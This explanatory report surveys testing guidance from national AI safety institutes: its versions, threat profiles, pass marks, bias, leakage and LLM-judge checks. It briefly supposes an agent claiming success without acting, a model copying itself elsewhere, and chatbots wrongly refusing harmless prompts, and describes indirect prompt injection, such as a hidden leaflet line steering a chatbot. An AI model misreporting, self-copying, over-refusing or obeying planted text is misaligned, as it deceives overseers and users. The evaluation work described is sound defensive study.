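# Evaluation and red-teaming guidance from national AI safety institutes

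## The institutes, their documents and the basic terms

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore each have one. Public bodies in these countries also publish voluntary guides for others who have to run such tests, from the few companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models to a retailer with a chatbot on its website. The guides cover what to measure, how to set up a test, what to record while it runs and how to report the result.

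The four institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

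### Who publishes the guidance

Two of the four institutes have changed their names, one of them twice, and older documents carry the older names. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the initials, UK AISI, stayed the same. The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), posted on Wednesday 4 June, places the announcement of its first new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on the Tuesday, so that name dates from 3 June 2025.

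It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the date of this second change is less certain. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) still used the old name in May 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that has kept its original publication date, had its new heading by 30 September 2026, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* called the centre "recently renamed" in late October, so early autumn 2026 is a fair guess. Both governments were shifting their emphasis from safety to security when they first changed the names.

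CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license models or fine developers. The U.S. Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, kept the institute there when it became CAISI. The centre gets access by agreement. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Edwards reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

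Singapore's main guide for testers, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital and media sectors, rather than from the AI safety institute. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind today's chatbots.) The kit is available through AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, a collection of Singapore's guides and testing tools. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has instead written for the Network, and its work there includes a paper on how to test AI systems as opposed to models.

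Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI, or J-AISI in its own English texts) publishes two guides under its own name, one on evaluation and one on red teaming. In Britain, the government's science and technology department, rather than the institute, published the 2023 paper on emerging processes for frontier AI safety, the oldest document in the field.

### The kinds of test

An *evaluation* is a set of tasks given to an AI model or system, with a method for scoring what it does. For example, a pharmacy chain that wants to put a chatbot on its website could evaluate it by asking it a hundred questions that customers ask at the counter and having a pharmacist mark each answer right or wrong. The other terms refer to particular kinds of evaluation or ways of doing one.

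A *benchmark* is a fixed, reusable set of test items with a scoring rule. A pharmacology exam with an answer key would be one example. Because the questions stay the same, scores can be compared across models and over time. The company Scale AI developed a benchmark called DualChem in partnership with the American centre. FedScoop describes it as 600 expert-curated chemistry questions on topics that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Models may learn the answers to a fixed set of questions once the questions circulate, so Scale has not released DualChem's data.

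*Red teaming* means testing a system from an attacker's point of view to find weaknesses in its protections. At the pharmacy, a tester might pose as a doctor who has lost her notes and try to get the chatbot to reveal what medicine another customer takes. She has no fixed list of questions. If one approach fails, she tries another, and a good red-teamer follows up whatever looks promising. J-AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) defines red teaming as a way for developers or providers to check, as a potential attacker would, whether their own measures against risk work.

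A *safeguard test* is narrower and measures how well a single safeguard holds. A safeguard is something a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Say the pharmacy has installed a filter against questions about dangerous doses. The testers send it 200 forbidden questions in different wordings and 200 innocent ones, then count how many forbidden questions get through and how many innocent ones are blocked. The boundary with red teaming is blurry. The Network's own guide, NAAIMES (2026), treats the two as one activity, adversarial probing for vulnerabilities, and notes that some of it, such as testing whether a model refuses, can run automatically.

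Safeguards also affect how to interpret a capability test. Edwards reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that it can examine capabilities and risks relevant to national security. A score from such a model is evidence of what the model can do with few or no safeguards, but it is poor evidence of what a member of the public could get from the released product.

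A *human uplift study* measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. The pharmacy could recruit 80 customers, randomly assign half to use the chatbot and give the other half only the printed leaflets, then ask everyone to draw up a week's schedule for three medicines. If 30 of the 40 chatbot users and 22 of the 40 leaflet readers get it right, the uplift is 75% minus 55%, or 20 percentage points. Without the comparison group, the pharmacy couldn't tell whether the 75% was due to the chatbot or to an easy task.

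Evaluators sometimes use benchmarks instead of uplift studies because benchmarks are much cheaper. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice gets from a language model, but the DualChem results it reported are model scores and involved no novices. A model may answer a chemistry question correctly in terms a beginner could not act on, or give a beginner useful help while missing some of the expert questions. A benchmark score can suggest where uplift is likely, but measuring it requires a study with people.

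An *agent test* evaluates an AI agent, which is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an ordering system. Suppose the pharmacy lets its chatbot reorder stock. The tester sets up a copy of the ordering system, tells the agent to have enough insulin on the shelf by Friday within a fixed budget, and then checks the orders it placed. The agent's own report matters less, since it may claim success without having ordered anything. Agent tests also involve extra choices, and NAAIMES names the agent's reliability, the design of the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools and returns their results) and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed-off environment in which the agent acts).

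### Testing a model and testing an application

A model is the trained network, which takes in text and returns text. An application is a product built around a model. The pharmacy's chatbot may run on the same model as many other chatbots, but it has its own standing instructions, store of leaflets and filter, and perhaps a connection to customers' records. A test of the model alone does not cover these parts of the application.

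The two kinds of test can give conflicting results in either direction. A model with an excellent score on medical questions will still give customers wrong information if the leaflet it uses is out of date. A model that readily explains dangerous doses may sit behind a filter that catches every such question, which makes the application safe even though the model alone is not. Some faults can also occur only in an application. For example, the model can leak the pharmacy's customer records only after somebody connects it to them.

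For this reason, the guides for deployers start from the product and its use. According to UK AISI, the Singapore institute's paper for the Network covers how to choose relevant risks, realistic test environments, and data that represent what users will do. It recommends measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it, and it combines scoring by fixed rules, language models and people. IMDA's kit, as the AI Verify Foundation summarises it, deals with five risks that many applications share: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, unwanted content, data leaks, and vulnerability to prompts written to make the application misbehave. Japan AISI's red-teaming guide includes a worked exercise on a system with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up passages in a document store and gives them to the model with the user's question. The pharmacy's chatbot,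 with its leaflets, would be such a system.

### The documents and their versions

Several of the documents have changed since 2024, and it is easy to pick up an old copy. J-AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) reached version 1.20 on 7 July 2026, which added and expanded items for AI agents. That version is available only in Japanese; the English text is still version 1.00, from September 2024, and lacks the new material. J-AISI's red-teaming guide also dates from September 2024, and version 1.10 added the worked exercise in March 2025. IMDA consulted on a draft of its kit until June 2025 and published version 1.0 in January 2026.

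The American documents are mostly unfinished. In January 2025, shortly before it was renamed, US AISI issued a second public draft of its guidelines on misuse risk, which NIST still lists among its announcements. NIST introduced another draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not seem to have published a final version. A companion volume, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark scores, and NIST intends it for procurers as well as evaluators and developers.

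NIST released two newer drafts for comment in 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) opened a consultation in August on NIST AI 200-2; TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives instead of using a ready-made test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses instead of "AI".

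| Issuer | Title | Current version and date | Intended user | Type of test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK science and technology department | *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* | October 2023 | Frontier developers | Evaluation and red teaming, within a wider set of safety processes | Final |
| US AISI, in NIST | *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) | Second public draft, January 2025 | Chiefly developers of foundation models | Assessment of misuse risk | Draft |
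| J-AISI | *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* | 1.10, March 2025 | Developers and providers of AI systems | Red teaming | Final |
| IMDA | *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-based Applications for Safety and Reliability* | 1.0, January 2026 | Businesses with LLM-based applications | Application tests for five risks | Final |
| CAISI, in NIST | *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) | Initial public draft, 30 January 2026 | Technical staff of developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Automated benchmarks | Draft |
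| NIST | AI 800-3, on statistical models for benchmark results | Early 2026 | Evaluators, practitioners, procurers, developers | Analysis of benchmark scores | Final |
| J-AISI | *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* | 1.20, 7 July 2026 (English: 1.00, September 2024) | Developers and providers of AI systems | Evaluation of AI systems, including agents | Final |
| NAAIMES | Best practice document | July 2026 | Third-party evaluators | Evaluation with existing benchmarks | Final |
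| NIST | *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) | Initial public draft, 7 August 2026 | Organisations that build their own evaluations | Custom assessments | Draft |
| NIST | *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) | Initial public draft, 24 November 2026 | Organisations that measure uplift | Uplift evaluation | Draft |

"Final" in the table means only that the issuer does not present the text as a draft. Japan AISI expects to keep revising both of its guides.

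### Which document to pick up first

A frontier developer should start with the 2023 British paper and the American draft on misuse risk, which cover what to test before and after a model's release. AI 800-2 is then useful for the benchmarks themselves, and the November draft is useful for concerns about what a person could do with the model's help.

IMDA's kit is the natural starting point for a company that deploys a chatbot, because it gives step-by-step guidance for applications built on LLMs. If the chatbot draws on the company's own documents, Japan AISI's worked red-teaming exercise is the closest published example, and the company should check that it has version 1.10. AI 800-2 is also meant for deployers, but it is written for technical staff.

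The Network's July 2026 document (NAAIMES) is a guide for third-party evaluators, meaning testers independent of both the developer and the deployer. It does not cover building new evaluations, interpreting results, red teaming or agent tests. For agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and to a protocol from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. An evaluator hired to attack a chatbot's protections would do better with the Japanese guide, and one who has to design a test from scratch would do better with the draft of AI 200-2.

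## Deciding what to test, when and by whom: the first guidance for frontier developers

Britain published the first official guidance for frontier developers in 2023. The United States followed with a longer text, covering only misuse, in two drafts in 2024 and 2025. Both deal with decisions made before testing: which dangers to test for, when in a model's life cycle to test, and who should do the testing.

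### Britain's 2023 paper

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the summit, and the paper gave readers something to compare them with. Companies already used some of the practices in the paper, while others were still ideas from academics and civil society. The government called the paper a "potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations" and warned against reading it as mandatory policy.

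The menu has nine processes. Under the first, responsible capability scaling, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, what it will do at each level of risk, and when it will pause. The next six cover model evaluations and red teaming, reporting and information sharing, security, a channel for vulnerability reports, labels for AI-generated material, and research on risks. Many leading companies had already made commitments on these six in July 2023. The government added two more, on monitoring for misuse and on controlling training data.

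### What to test, and when

The UK government wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as writing code that exploits software flaws, manipulating people, or helping someone build a biological, chemical or radiological weapon. It also wants tests of system security and of societal harms such as bias, though it concedes that bias is hard to define.

A further heading, controllability, is less clear. The government defines a controllability problem as a model's propensity to use its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want, but its example, whether a model could copy itself and run on other computers, is a capability. A tester who finds that a model can do this still doesn't know whether it would do so unprompted, and the government offers no method for finding out.

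The developer starts testing before the model exists, by examining earlier or similar models to see how dangerous capabilities grow with size. During training and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of data), it tests the model at checkpoints set in advance and may pause or adjust the training in response. The most extensive tests come between training and release. Their intensity depends on the model's capabilities and novelty, its expected uses, and the number of people it is likely to affect.

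After release, the developer repeats the tests at regular intervals and whenever a major update makes the old results obsolete. A bad result can still lead it to tighten safeguards, limit access or roll back the release. Companies that deploy the model should also run tests for their own setting, using information from the developer.

Red teaming gets less attention than evaluation, although the two share a heading. The government recommends it at the same checkpoints but does not explain how to set a red team's goal or judge its success.

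### What outside evaluators need

Much of the advice on testing concerns outsiders. The UK government considers them most important just before release, when a developer may be about to do something irreversible, such as publishing the model's weights. (The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it.)

Developers should give outside evaluators enough time, a version of the model without its safety measures, and a secure way to fine-tune it. The unprotected version should be tested because the public would be exposed to it if someone stole the weights or users bypassed the safeguards. Where possible, evaluators should also be able to study every component of the finished system, including filters and plug-ins. Access to a family of related models would help them forecast how capabilities will grow.

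An evaluator who downloads a model could leak it or have it stolen. The government therefore wants evaluators to use the model only through an interface that prevents copying, unless the developer can be sure of adequate security. Tests that involve national security may need cleared officials in a secure environment. Evaluators should be free to share their results, except for proprietary information and details that could cause substantial harm or distort competition. The government also wants developers to minimise conflicts of interest, but it does not specify who should choose or pay the evaluators.

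### What to report, and to whom

At the time, some companies already published model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model and its limits. The UK government asked for much more information, most of it for governments. Before training, a developer would describe the planned model and its data, the maximum computing power it expected to use and who would supply it, and the dangerous capabilities it predicted. It would also explain why the training run was safe enough to start. During training, it would send test results from each checkpoint and report whether any dangerous capability was unexpected.

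At release, the report would cover the model's capabilities and risks both before and after safety measures. It would also give the time and resources spent on the evaluation, the evaluators' expertise and independence, their level of access, and the limitations they expected. A reader can use these details to judge a reassuring result. For instance, if evaluators found nothing after two days with a fully safeguarded model, that is weak evidence of what an attacker could do in six months.

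Developers would also tell governments about safety incidents and near misses, reporting the most serious as soon as possible. Other AI companies would get lessons learned and some details of incidents. Outside evaluators might get much of what governments get, decided case by case. The public would get a model card and summaries of risk assessments and test results, without commercially sensitive details or anything that would help people find vulnerabilities or spread dangerous capabilities.

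### How the companies measured up

The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six companies that published policies ahead of the summit: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), an informal assessment from a non-profit that researches AI risk, lists Inflection as a seventh company that the government had asked for a policy. It describes most of the government's requests as fine but says that company policy did not address some key priorities at all.

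Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the companies' policies more systematically in a rapid review. They counted 42 practices in the government's paper, and a group of 15 researchers scored each company's published policy on every one. A policy earned two points for each practice it met, one for each it possibly met and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

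These are shares of points, so a company that "maybe" met every practice would score 50% without clearly meeting any. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers from a letter of 5 October, three weeks before the paper came out. The government shared the paper with the companies before publication, but a low score could still mean only that a company had left something out of its reply. The reviewers thought, for example, that Anthropic had lost points on training data because it took the question to be about users' data.

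The results for individual practices are more useful than the ranking. No company met the practice on outside scrutiny of training data or the practice on preparing to withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments. All six met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that it might be too vague.

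In October 2023, Anthropic was the only one of the six with a published policy on capability scaling. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies, including all six. Publishing these policies has become more common, but nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with the 42 practices.

### The American drafts

The American text, AI 800-1, began with an executive order of October 2023, which required the Commerce Department to produce guidelines for red-teaming tests. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) dates the first draft to 26 July 2024. The second, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed on 15 January 2025. A dual-use foundation model here is a large general-purpose model that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that could seriously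 threaten security or public safety.

AI 800-1 has a narrower scope than the British paper. It covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. It also covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other tools.

SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, objected to the first draft, arguing that nobody could yet measure misuse risk well. It wanted practices that lacked technical guidance to be labelled "aspirational". In the second draft, NIST concedes that developers may be unable to fully achieve some objectives with present science. The new draft also has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, according to the notice on FR Tracker. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed its fuller advice for other companies in the supply chain.

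NIST seems never to have finalised AI 800-1. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and a year later NIST's web page for such documents, *Guidelines* (2024), still offered only the second draft. By June 2026 NIST had announced later papers in the same series, AI 800-3 and 800-4, but apparently no final 800-1. The institute's change of name and priorities in 2025 may be part of the reason. The guidance is best cited as a draft.

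### From a threat profile to a deployment decision

NIST's method begins before training, when the developer uses proxy models, which are deployed models with similar capabilities, to estimate what the new model will be able to do. The developer records which proxy models it used and how it expects the new model to differ from them.

The developer then writes *threat profiles*. Each describes someone who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the resulting harm. The developer documents why its list of profiles is broad enough and how it will update the list. It also estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm in each profile. Where it can, it compares its past predictions with what proxy models did, which helps later readers judge how far to trust its forecasts.

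The developer then plans safeguards for each expected capability. It explains in writing why these should be adequate and what it will do if tests show that they aren't. If theft of the model would be dangerous, it also summarises how it protects the weights.

Capability testing starts with cheap, often automated tasks, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A model that fails at something much easier than the real misuse probably can't manage the misuse itself. Success is weaker evidence, because an easy test may leave out what makes the real task hard. Testers should therefore follow an unclear or worrying result with more expensive and realistic tests. Failure counts as evidence only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed, so NIST asks them to get the best performance they can through better prompts, tools or fine-tuning, which is called capability elicitation.

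For each threat profile, the developer keeps the list of tasks, the results and a representative part of the test data. It describes the method in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and explains how the tasks relate to the feared misuse and where that link is uncertain.

A red team then attacks the safeguards. NIST wants the team to have a defined goal, a measure of success and no incentive to fail. The record covers the team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time. A summary of the results includes the team's own view of the outcome.

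Finally, the developer estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. NIST suggests adding a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning after release, and a larger one where the harm is severe or the estimate is uncertain. If the risk is still too high, the developer considers changing or delaying the deployment. A developer that goes ahead records the level of access it will give and why it judges the risk acceptable.

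The two texts place their tests at similar points in a model's life:

| Stage | British paper (2023) | AI 800-1, second draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Test earlier or similar models | Forecast from proxy models; write threat profiles |
| During training | Test at checkpoints fixed in advance | Test capabilities, more often if the forecast is uncertain |
| Before release | Test extensively, with outside evaluators | Test capabilities; red-team safeguards; estimate residual risk |
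| Inside a product | Deployers test for their own setting | Test again in the downstream system |
| After release | Test regularly and after major updates | Monitor misuse; check that detection works; support outside researchers |

### A worked example: planning tests for cyber misuse

Suppose a developer is about to train a model that it expects to be much better at writing code than its last one. The developer wants to know whether criminals could use the model to break into computer networks.

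A developer that follows the British paper first tests its existing models on finding and exploiting software flaws. It then sets a risk threshold. The UK government gives the example of avoiding a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks, and asks for observations specific enough that different observers would agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold. The developer might set the threshold at breaking into three or more of 20 practice networks without human help. It could also set a warning level at one network to give itself time to prepare. Finally, it commits to a response, such as giving only vetted customers access to a model above the threshold.

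The developer runs the 20 tests at each checkpoint and, before release, gives outside evaluators a version of the model without safeguards. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer tells the government, then reports again before deployment once it has added protections and reassessed the risk. When the developer later gives the model a web browser, it considers doing a new risk assessment.

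Under AI 800-1, a developer starts by profiling the criminals who might misuse its model. One profile might be a ransomware gang that relies on ready-made tools and spends a fifth of its working time adapting malicious software to each target. NIST's cyber appendix has a calculation for such a case. If the model automates that work completely, each attack takes 80% as long as before, so the gang can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks. If gangs of this kind cause $400 million of damage a year, the added risk is a quarter of that, or $100 million. NIST warns that the real effect may be smaller, because each extra target may be harder to attack, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

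The first test could use "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. If the new model does worse on them than models already available to the public, that is some evidence that it adds little risk. If it does better, the developer moves on to a realistic practice network. The developer gives the model the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, and tunes the prompts on a separate set of tasks. It also checks whether solutions to the test tasks were in the training data, and considers recording the cost of each run, because a gang has a limited budget for an attack.

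Then the red team tries to get the safeguarded model to help with an attack on a practice system. The team has only two weeks for work that a real gang might spend months on, so the developer can give it extra access or split the task into easier parts. If the team succeeds, the developer could improve the safeguards and test again, delay the release, or give verified defenders access first. NIST cautions that a head start for defenders has limits because organisations are slow to install patches and many old systems can no longer receive them.

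### What the developer still has to decide

Both texts leave the threshold to the developer. The British paper explains what makes a good threshold, but in its example the developer sets the figure of three networks. NIST asks whether the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, which the organisation also sets. Two developers could therefore follow the same guidance and get the same results, but reach opposite decisions.

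Sample size matters just as much, and neither text gives a minimum number of tasks or attempts. A model with a 10% chance of breaking into each of the 20 networks, independently of the others, will succeed twice on average. That is below the threshold, but the model has about a 32% chance of succeeding three or more times. A more dangerous model, with a 20% chance on each network, has about a 21% chance of staying below the threshold. A developer that runs the test once could therefore restrict the first model and release the second.

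The reporting advice is detailed about content but includes no template, so two companies could cover every item and still produce reports that are hard to compare. The UK government lists items to report and mentions model cards, while NIST asks for regular public reports, for example with each new major version. The guidance also doesn't specify how long "sufficient time" for outside evaluators is, although a developer in a hurry and an evaluator with a difficult model are likely to disagree about it.

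Neither text gives an outsider power over the release. In the example, evaluators might report that the model broke into five networks, and the government might learn of this before launch, but the developer would still decide whether that result should stop the release.

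## Testing an application: the guides from Singapore and Japan

A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model usually can't retrain the model, but it can test and change the product around it. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) guides such a company through three steps: choosing risks and pass marks, running the tests, and analysing the results. IMDA wrote it mainly for the period just before launch, when the filters and other safeguards are in place. Japan's guide to evaluation perspectives is closer to a checklist and covers the whole life of a system.

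### How Singapore's kit came about

IMDA based its guide partly on tests of real products. More than 30 companies carried out these tests in a range of sectors through the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA launched with the AI Verify Foundation. More than 60 companies later responded to the public consultation.

In one of the Pilot's cases, the testing company AIDX Tech examined a chatbot that gives health information to the public in Singapore. AIDX Tech used about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts, and concluded that the test had to include realistic user behaviour as well as synthetic prompts. IMDA gives all testers similar advice. But its case studies mostly explain methods and give few scores, so readers can't judge from them how well the products did.

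The clearest change from the May 2025 draft to version 1.0 seems to be the addition of bias in decision making as a risk. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, which documents the kit's ready-made tests and appears to follow the draft, lists only four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts. Version 1.0 also replaces "data disclosure" with "data leakage".

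### Choosing the risks and the pass marks

The tester first lists the ways people will use the application, then checks which of the five risks apply to each use and how much harm a failure could do. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on triage. A summary could omit a condition or invent one. The triage advice could be wrong or recommend a lower level of care for some groups of patients. IMDA considers data leakage and adversarial prompts less of a concern because only staff use the chatbot, though it still advises a few simple tests. This seems to slightly understate the risk to medical records, since staff can also look up patients they have no reason to see.

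Some applications need more testing than others. Failures do more harm if, for example, the users are children or the application is connected to other systems. Failures are more likely if nobody reviews the output, or if the company has fine-tuned the model, which can weaken the model's own safeguards.

IMDA wants the organisation to set its pass marks before testing, so that nobody moves them after seeing the results. For illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, the benchmark pass mark should be zero failures. In other cases, the organisation can compare the application with the people who used to do the job, a competing product, the underlying model or the application's previous version.

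Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. An application tested on all of them could respond unsafely to 80 and still pass, although a single failure on a high-stakes question requires investigation. IMDA lets organisations lower a pass mark after testing if they can justify it, for instance because they have added another safeguard. Anyone judging the result should ask for the original mark and the reason for the change.

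### Building the test set

A public benchmark saves work if it matches the application's purpose. Otherwise the tester works with subject experts to write a custom set of prompts that resemble what users will type. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one.

Sets of this size can miss uncommon failures. If an application fails on 1% of prompts, a set of 100 has about a 37% chance of showing no failures. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk, but this looks too low. If failures are independent, 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. IMDA is still right that testers should add red teaming where rare failures matter, instead of relying on a fixed set.

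The tests come in two kinds. An output test checks the application's output without examining its internal parts. A component test examines one part, such as a filter, either alone or by comparing the application's behaviour with and without it. Component tests are most useful after a bad result, but they can also reveal a fault even when the application's answer is correct.

### Tests for the five risks

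To test for hallucination and inaccuracy, the tester compares the application's answers with correct ones. Exact matching works for multiple-choice questions. IMDA recommends splitting longer answers into separate claims, then measuring how many are correct (precision) and how much of the expected answer they cover (completeness, or recall). If there is no expected answer, the tester can check whether the documents the application used support each claim. The test questions should also include some outside the application's subject, which the application should decline to answer.

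IMDA compares the errors of an application with a document store to those of a student in an open-book exam, who either failed to find the right chapter or found it and misread it. Testers can tell these two faults apart by recording which passages the application retrieved for each question.

Bias tests are for applications that make or recommend decisions about people. Suppose the pharmacy from the earlier examples uses an LLM to screen job applicants, and the LLM recommends 40 of 50 qualified men but only 30 of 50 qualified women. The *true positive rates* are 80% and 60%, so qualified women are less likely to be recommended. Comparing these rates is a parity test, which requires reliable labels of who is qualified. A perturbation test doesn't need those labels. The tester changes "female" to "male" on each CV, leaves the rest alone, and counts how often the recommendation changes.

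A company has to decide which measure of fairness matters most, because no system can satisfy them all at once. If true positive rates are equal, good candidates from each group are equally likely to be accepted, but the system may still accept weak candidates from one group more often.

For undesirable content, IMDA asks what kinds the application produces, how easily a user can obtain them, and whether the application also refuses legitimate requests. What counts as undesirable depends partly on local law and the product's purpose. Testers check for wrongful refusals because an application that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. XSTest, a public benchmark, therefore includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. If harmful text gets past a filter, the tester looks up the score the filter gave it. A very low score means that the filter failed to recognise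 the text as harmful, while a score just under the blocking threshold suggests that the threshold is too high.

Testing for data leakage requires custom prompts, because only the company knows which secrets its application can reach. Most prompts should target specific data, such as a named customer's phone number. Testers can also plant made-up markers, called "canary phrases", in the document store and check whether the application outputs them. IMDA distinguishes the leakage rate from the compliance rate, which counts attempts to comply even when they fail. A chatbot that gives a wrong address when asked for a real one has leaked nothing, but its compliance is still a warning sign.

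Adversarial prompts try to override the application's safety mechanisms. The user types a direct attack, while an indirect attack is placed in something the application reads, such as a supplier's leaflet with a hidden line telling the chatbot to recommend one brand. IMDA lists public collections of such attacks, which testers may need to adapt. To test Changi Airport's chatbot, the company Prism Eval used software that writes an attack, scores the reply and revises the attack. Japan's separate red-teaming guide covers how to plan such exercises.

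### Checking an LLM judge against people

Many of these tests produce too many free-text answers for people to mark, so testers use an LLM judge. IMDA warns that such judges can be inconsistent between runs and tend to favour longer answers. It recommends that human experts check a smaller sample, but its advice on choosing graders gives no minimum level of agreement.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has answered 2,000 questions and a judge has marked every answer acceptable or unacceptable. The pharmacy picks 100 answers at random, and a pharmacist marks them without seeing the judge's marks.

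| | Judge: unacceptable | Judge: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist: unacceptable | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Pharmacist: acceptable | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The two agree on 12 + 76 = 88 answers, or 88%, but a judge that accepted every answer would still have agreed with the pharmacist on 80. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement by chance. With these totals, the two would agree by chance on 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.84 = 70.4% of answers. Kappa is (88 − 70.4) ÷ (100 − 70.4), or about 0.59, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

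Counting the two kinds of error separately is more informative. The judge missed 8 of the 20 unacceptable answers (40%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 80 acceptable ones (5%). If the questions are about doses, missing an unacceptable answer is much more serious than flagging an acceptable one.

The errors also distort comparisons between versions. If the pharmacy improves the chatbot until only 5% of its answers are unacceptable, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge will catch 30 of the 50 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. It will also wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 good ones, so most of its flags will be false alarms. The reported failure rate will fall from 16% to about 8%, although the true rate has fallen from 20% to 5%.

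The pharmacy can give the judge clearer criteria, but it should then check the judge on a fresh sample, because it wrote the new criteria to fit the first one. Having a second pharmacist grade the same answers would also help. If the two pharmacists agree on only 90% of them, the judge has little room to improve on its 88%. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) also advises testers to check a judge's reliability under stress and not to use a judge by default.

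### What a Moonshot grade shows

Project Moonshot is the AI Verify Foundation's open-source testing tool, and IMDA is gradually adding the kit's recommended tests to it. The user connects an application, chooses a "cookbook" of tests for one risk, sets the number of prompts and provides access to a judge if necessary. According to the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, Moonshot converts the final score into a grade from A to E, but the instructions don't give the cut-offs between grades. The foundation suggests using grades to compare applications or versions, and leaves users to decide what is acceptable.

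A good grade can mislead if the test doesn't fit the application. The data disclosure cookbook uses 100 privacy prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, with GPT-4o as judge. IMDA notes that these prompts do not directly test for data leakage. The pharmacy's chatbot could therefore get an A and still reveal a customer's prescriptions to anyone who asks for them by name. The hallucination cookbook that AI Verify Foundation describes has 17,487 general-knowledge questions and 276 on Singapore, but none of them would test the chatbot on the pharmacy's leaflets.

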